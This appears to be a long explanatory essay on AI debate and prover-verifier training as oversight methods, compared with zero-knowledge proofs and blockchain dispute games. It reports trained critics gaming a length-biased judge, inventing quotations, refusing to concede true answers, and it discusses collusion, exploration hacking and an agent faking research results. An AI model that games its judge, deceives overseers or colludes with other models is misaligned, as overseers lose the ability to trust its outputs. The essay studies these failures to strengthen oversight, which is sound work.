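In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long text. Accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless something restricts the players. Their limit of up to 150 words prevented the collapse, but it may keep a critic from explaining a subtle error.

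Even with the limit, the critic used capital letters and quibbled over the wording of problems. In most runs, it was told to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded, since it received no reward when the proposer won. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this to some extent, because users will see only the proposer's first answer. In their view, it is acceptable for the critic to lie during training as long as the proposer learns to answer correctly. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

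Telling the truth persuasively seems to be hard to learn. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favored, and it improved only slowly. When they rewarded it for judging solutions itself, it learned to do so reasonably well. The critic could therefore recognize many of the right answers but had trouble convincing the judge of them, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

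Further debate helped when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic then began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable and brought the proposer's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge and no reply. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a reply made no difference.

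Researchers disagree about whether the critic has to be trained. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and up to 50 critiques of each solution, then favoring those that did best with a weak judge. On programming problems, favoring solutions this way lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented the drop. Favoring the strongest critiques as well had no measurable effect. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that an untrained critic was no better than no critic, and concluded that the two sides must learn together.

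The amount of optimisation may explain the difference. Arcadia Alignment chose among at most 20 solutions at a time, whereas a long training run gives the proposer many more chances to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a better critic might start to matter once the proposer has learned to exploit the ordinary one. Its main experiment also covered only 28 problems.

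An opponent protects the judge only if it tries to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that models that are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge, so they recommend starting debate training with models that aren't yet inclined to collude. Kenton and colleagues did find that training overcame an instruction to give wrong answers, because solving the problem earned more reward. They call this a mild test, since the model had only been told to mislead the judge and had no learned tendency to do so.

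### Teaching a verifier to ask questions

Cem Anil and others introduced prover-verifier games in 2021. These games train the verifier as well as the prover, whereas debate training usually leaves the judge unchanged. The prover is trained to get its claim accepted whether or not it is true, and the verifier is trained to decide correctly. The verifier trains on problems with known answers, in the hope that what it learns will also work on new ones.

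OpenAI researchers led by Jan Hendrik Kirchner applied the idea to school mathematics in 2024. Their prover sometimes had to argue for a right answer and sometimes for a wrong one, and its honest solutions became easier for people to check. However, it solved only 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026).

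Kim and Lee avoided this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check. In their test the pair scored 56.9%, almost the same as the solver alone, while a single model trained to do both jobs reached only 22.3%. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) came closer to a traditional interactive proof by letting the verifier ask questions over several rounds. The first test used graphs, networks of points joined by lines. The verifier had to decide whether two graphs had the same structure, but it was deliberately made too weak to do this reliably alone. It could pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. If the graphs have the same structure, the prover can always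 find a match.

After training, the verifier recognised matching graphs almost perfectly, but it did no better than before when the prover could send only one message or when there were two provers, as in debate. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, because asking for a matching point works very well with one prover and is harder to learn with two.

In the second test, which was closer to real work, a verifier based on GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a short Python program did what its description said, with help from provers based on the stronger GPT-4o. Half the programs contained a planted bug, typically made by changing about seven characters. The researchers trained the models in eight rounds, each time on conversations from earlier rounds. Letting the verifier question one prover, or two provers separately, improved accuracy by around 11% compared with a verifier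 trained alone.

They also ran the trained models ten times on each program and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time. Most of the methods reduced this number, and questioning two provers separately reduced it most. Debate also did particularly well after a change to the training procedure. This number is a better indication of soundness than average accuracy, because repeating the check doesn't help with a program that fools the verifier every time.

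### Why an equilibrium is weaker than soundness

Hammond and Adam-Day prove that in their game, the prover and verifier form a valid proof system exactly when they have reached an equilibrium in which neither can do better by changing strategy. In this kind of equilibrium, the verifier chooses its strategy first, knowing that the prover will respond with the best strategy it can find.

Kim and Lee's proof for their own game shows why an equilibrium implies soundness. If there were a false argument that the verifier would accept, a dishonest prover could earn more by using it, so the players wouldn't be at an equilibrium. This reasoning is correct, but it assumes that the dishonest prover has found every attack that would work. In practice, a prover may stop improving because its training has got stuck, and a stronger model might later find an attack it missed.

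In the first section's sum-check example, the false total had at most a 2/101 chance of acceptance. The proof of this bound covers every strategy a prover could use, including those nobody has thought of.

Training also tends to minimise the average error, whereas Hammond and Adam-Day's theorem requires the worst-case error to be small. A verifier can have a tiny average error and still always accept one particular false claim. A prover can then make that claim, just as a debater can choose the questions that a judge gets wrong. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which a low average error also limits the worst-case error, but note that these conditions don't always hold. They write that their methods should not "be understood as guaranteeing safety".

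Models may also fail to get close to an equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play the original version of prover-estimator debate on questions about stories. The estimator's probabilities never became reliably better, and the prover's behavior hardly changed. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. But the provers often split a claim into parts that had little to do with it, so the models may have been too weak to play the game. The experiment gives little indication of how a stronger model would do.

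Worst-case soundness is still possible if only the prover learns. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point to self-proving models, which learn to convince a fixed, hand-designed verifier. The verifier is sound against every prover, and training affects only how often the model proves a true claim. This requires knowing how to write such a verifier for the task.

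Zhang and colleagues apply the same principle to a person checking a model's answer. If a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, the person can check one of its J requirements, chosen at random, against the records. A bad schedule fails this check with probability at least 1/J, however the model argues for it. But people make mistakes, and in this protocol one failed check is enough to reject the claim. A person who wrongly fails 1% of correct entries would reject a perfect schedule with 50 requirements about 40% of the time.

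### Newer models without the training

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tested a prover and verifier on recent models without training either. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims. The verifier can challenge the weakest claim several times before it accepts or rejects the answer. The researchers counted an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepted it and the prover had never changed it.

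When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier, 77% of answers to difficult science questions met this standard, and 84.2% of those were right. The remaining answers were right about 30 percentage points less often. These figures imply that a little over half of the wrong answers still counted as reliable.

GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4-mini as its verifier was much stricter. Only 43% of its answers met the standard, but 97.6% of those were right. By the same calculation, about 5% of the wrong answers met the standard, which brought the protocol closer to soundness, but it was much less complete because it withheld nearly half of the right answers.

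These are averages over a set of questions, and the provers were trying to answer correctly. In two tests, Zhang and colleagues also told provers to defend wrong answers, and the verifier rejected most of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection of expert questions, some weaker pairs of models accepted answers that were no more likely to be right than the ones they rejected, and sometimes less likely. Sedoc and colleagues think the verifiers didn't know enough about the subjects to tell a good defence from a bad one.

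## Where debate resembles the deployed systems and where it differs

The table compares debate with the deployed systems. An ordinary test here means a run in which every party follows the rules.

| Case | What the guarantee rested on | What failed | Would ordinary tests have shown it? | Who found it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zcash's first set-up, 2016–2018 | Destroyed secrets and Pinocchio's security proof | Extra public parameters that the proof did not cover | No | A cryptographer at the company | New SNARK and new set-up |
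| Veil Cash and FoomCash, 2026 | Two independent parameters | Developers skipped a set-up step | No | An exploiter, then rescuers | Rescuers removed the money |
| Zcash's Orchard pool, 2022–2026 | A circuit that enforced the payment rules | A missing constraint | No | An engineer hired to look, using AI | Corrected circuit, formal proofs, new pool |
| Fiat–Shamir verifiers, 2022–2024 | Challenges the prover could not influence | Data left out of the hash | No | Auditors and academics | Hash the missing data |
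| Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol with Fiat–Shamir, 2025 | A hash function that behaves like a random oracle | A program could compute its own challenge | No | Academic cryptographers | Proposed: a hash too complex for the circuit |
| Hash-based zkVMs, 2025 | A conjecture about codes | Versions of the conjecture were false | No | Mathematicians | More samples, or settings that need no conjecture |
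| SP1's jump instruction | A circuit that matched the processor standard | A skipped step crashed the prover | Yes | A standard set of tests | Fixed in the next release |
| Arbitrum's 2020 dispute game | One honest challenger | Accomplices could stall it | No | Described by the designers of BoLD | Approved players only, then BoLD |
| Optimism's dispute game, 2024 | A referee that applied the rules correctly | Errors in the game's contracts | Unlikely | Auditors, after launch | Trusted fallback, then an upgrade |
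| Base's dispute game, 2024–2026 | Challengers with enough money | The money might have run out | No | Base | A proof for every result |
| AI debate, in experiments | An honest debater who can win and a judge who is right on leaf questions | Obfuscated arguments, biased judges | Only where researchers know the answers | Researchers testing it | New protocols and length limits |

Ordinary tests caught only the SP1 bug, which an honest prover could run into. The column on who found the flaws is less reliable because it would omit anyone who secretly exploited Zcash.

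Researchers have compared debate with proof systems before, mainly in theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that doubly-efficient debate was inspired by single-prover protocols in which the honest prover is also efficient. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, they cite work on refereed delegation, the theory behind dispute games. Chen and colleagues compare the two as cryptographers and argue that debate replaces the formal description of a computation with assumptions about the debaters. Some theorists hope that debate will eventually play the role in AI training that cryptographic protocols play in secure computer systems.

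### What the failures have in common

In most of these cases the theorems were correct but didn't cover what people had built. NVD's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019), the US government's entry for the first Zcash flaw, classifies it as an improper check for unusual conditions, even though the programmers had followed the published design.

The mistakes were often small. zkSecurity describes a 2019 bug in a circuit library that could have let someone empty Tornado Cash, a privacy pool. One line stored a value without constraining it, much as in the Orchard bug. The firm suspects that developers worry about the difficult mathematics and miss simpler errors.

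Debate has a similar gap between theory and practice. Its theorems assume, for example, that a transcript is complete or that an argument is stable. Most experiments have used short debates that don't follow the protocols in the theorems, so good results in those experiments don't show that the assumptions hold.

Tests with honest parties don't help much with soundness in either setting. zkSecurity (2026) calls a missing link between two values in a circuit "invisible on the happy path", because an honest prover makes the values agree anyway. A loop that stops one row too early can also leave a dishonest prover free to choose some of the values. In debate, a judge who does well on ordinary questions may do badly against a debater that has learned which questions to raise. Researchers need to test the judge against a debater that is trying to deceive it, and even if that debater fails, a better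 deceiver might succeed.

Someone also has to be motivated to look for the flaw. According to Unchained's *AI-Assisted Audit Uncovers Critical Zcash Orchard Vulnerability*, the flaw in Orchard had escaped years of scrutiny. Hornby found it less than two months after Shielded Labs hired him. In *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, Schneier (2026) calls this "fast enough to be embarrassing".

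Debate provides this motivation more directly than most rollups do, because a debater earns reward every time it wins. But it earns the same reward when the judge believes a false objection. Hornby could demonstrate the flaw by creating counterfeit coins on a test network, whereas a debater who finds a real flaw still has to persuade the judge.

Honest participants also bear a heavy burden in both settings. An honest SNARK prover does far more work than someone who just runs the program, and Arbitrum's defenders might have to raise hundreds of millions of dollars to answer false claims. An honest debater may have to find one false step among a hundred. Designers have tried to shift some of this burden to the dishonest side. BoLD uses deposits, and prover-estimator debate makes hidden flaws count against whoever made the argument.

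### Where the comparison breaks down

A proof system's designers can make its soundness error as small as they like by using a larger field or repeating the check. Repeating a debate with new judges reduces error only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes, and UK AISI describes human biases as "highly correlated across time and across different judges".

Repetition wouldn't have protected Orchard either, because a proof that exploited the missing constraint would have passed every time. But that flaw was a definite mistake in code, which engineers could find and correct. They had a corrected circuit running within days of finding it. In June 2025, zkSecurity found that a program on the Solana blockchain mishandled challenges generated by the prover, and the developers paused the program and disabled the vulnerable parts.

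Developers can give a human judge better instructions and tools, or choose different judges. But they cannot prove that the improved judge is sound, and with further training the debaters may find a different weakness in the judge.

Formal verification still requires some human judgment, because somebody has to decide whether a theorem describes the right property. People can get this wrong, as the faulty specifications for SP1 show. But reviewers can spend weeks on a specification, and it won't change in response to their mistakes. A judge in a debate gets a new question each time, and the debater who steered the argument towards it may benefit from a wrong answer.

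Some of those questions will be difficult even for experts. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Splitting a task into such questions helps if each is easier than the whole, but it isn't yet known how often that is true in alignment research.

Combining the answers is another problem. A circuit accepts only if every constraint holds, whereas a judge assessing safety has to weigh uncertain evidence. Ten papers might each suggest that a model is safe while all relying on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong, so a judge who treated them as independent would be far too confident.

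A human judge may also become weaker relative to the debaters. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that simple oversight methods succeeded, and found that the human judges had probably benefited from knowing things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, whereas sum-check's soundness doesn't depend on how capable the prover is.

Finally, programmers write the honest prover in a deployed proof system, whereas an honest debater has to come from training. In a single-prover proof, nobody has to examine the prover, but a debate judge depends on at least one debater being willing and able to expose a lie.

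### What a safety case for debate must show

A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that its system will be safe where it plans to use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out what such an argument would need if a developer trained an AI research agent through debate. It considers the danger that the agent sabotages the developer's research, for example by faking results.

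Their agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. To show that this is safe, they have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. With play that good, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
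4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The first claim could fail if a debater avoids certain winning arguments so that training doesn't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to reliably rule out this behavior, called exploration hacking. One of their ideas is to keep training one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't avoiding winning arguments. But a search can fail to find a weakness that exists. Nobody broke into FoomCash for about eight months, even though the reward was public and the verifier was broken the whole time.

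The debate protocol must also prevent obfuscated arguments. The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate for this, which was unpublished at the time and whose main theorem later needed a correction. Zcash's first flaw also came from a protocol that had no security proof, but researchers found the mistake in the debate theorem before anyone had deployed the protocol. If an argument is unstable, the protocol should return no answer. Like the SP1 crash, that would be a failure of completeness, so it would be inconvenient but wouldn't mislead anyone.

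A debater might also use one word with different meanings in different parts of an argument. Each part could look correct to a judge who sees only that part, even though the conclusion doesn't follow. Orchard had a similar problem, because the copies of a value matched each other but nothing tied them to the value in the address. Cross-examination can expose such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

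Debate also needs human judgments that are good enough, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be one of the hardest requirements to meet. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that Anthropic's research agenda identifies the same weakness. The closest parallel in a deployed system is Optimism's referee, because a correct method for narrowing a dispute doesn't help if the referee gets the last step wrong.

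In practice, a model would imitate the human judges, so the developers must also show that it imitates them accurately and doesn't collude with the debaters. zkSecurity had a similar problem when it rewrote the Orchard circuit in Lean by hand, because a proof about the Lean version was useful only if that version matched the original.

The claim about continued training depends partly on developers configuring the training correctly and carrying it out. People sometimes skip a necessary step when omitting it causes no visible failure, as happened with Veil Cash and FoomCash.

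### How much error the agent's work can tolerate

The fourth claim works only if no single mistake can do much damage. Suppose one decision can cause harm of at most h, the developers retrain the agent every k decisions, and debate leaves an error rate of ε. Ignoring constants, Buhl and colleagues' bound on the total harm over T decisions is:

hk√T + hεT

The first term comes from the delay before retraining, and its average per decision shrinks over time. The second comes from errors that debate doesn't correct, so its average stays the same. If k is 10 and ε is one in a thousand, the two terms are equal after 100 million decisions, and the second is larger after that.

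Before using the agent's final paper, the developers would run several debates on it and keep it only if it passed every one. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate independently, its chance of passing ten in a row would be about one in ten million. But if it passed the first debate because the judges shared a blind spot, the other nine would add nothing.

Limiting the damage is therefore important even if the debates seem to work. Zcash's turnstile protected the currency's total supply when Orchard's circuit failed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers for using safety cases to justify a system after development, and too rarely to reduce possible harm throughout the system's life, as older safety-critical industries do. The criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who plan the isolation and continued training in advance, but they still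 conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques.

### Does debate need to stop every adversary?

The comparison with proof systems may hold debate to too high a standard. A blockchain verifier has to reject forged proofs from anyone trying to steal money, and accepting a single one may be enough to empty an account. A debate judge only has to provide a useful training signal. If the judge rewards right answers often enough, a model might learn to give right answers even if many verdicts are wrong.

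An error rate that would ruin a rollup might be harmless in debate, because machine learning can tolerate a lot of random error. For example, an image classifier can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is slightly more common than any particular wrong label. Buhl and colleagues likewise expect random errors by the judge to average out during training.

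This is a good argument about random errors, but it doesn't cover systematic ones. A classifier can't influence who labels the digits or what mistakes they make, whereas a debater chooses what the judge sees. Training reinforces whatever wins, so it pushes the debater toward arguments that exploit the judge's errors.

Suppose honest arguments win 60% of the time and a trick wins 90%, but the debater uses the trick in only one argument out of a thousand. If each round of training makes arguments more common in proportion to how often they win, the ratio of trick arguments to honest ones grows by a factor of 1.5 per round. After 18 rounds, the trick is more common than honest arguments. At the start, the trick had almost no effect on the judge's average accuracy, so testing that average would not have revealed the danger.

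Real training is less tidy than this, but something similar happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, where fake verdicts spread to almost every solution. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. In the example, an opponent who exposed the trick often enough would make it die out, even if it still fooled the judge 55% of the time, down from 90%.

During training, debate therefore needs honest arguments to win more often than any trick the debaters can find, after the opponent has had a chance to reply. It doesn't need the tiny soundness error of a cryptographic proof. This requirement is weaker than soundness against every possible prover, but stronger than requiring the judge to be right on average.

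Errors that remain after training may still matter when the agent is in use. Buhl and colleagues can't tell where those errors will be, so they assume each one does as much harm as a highly capable adversary could cause. This assumption would be too pessimistic if people make fewer mistakes when the consequences are severe, which they suggest only as a plausible guess.
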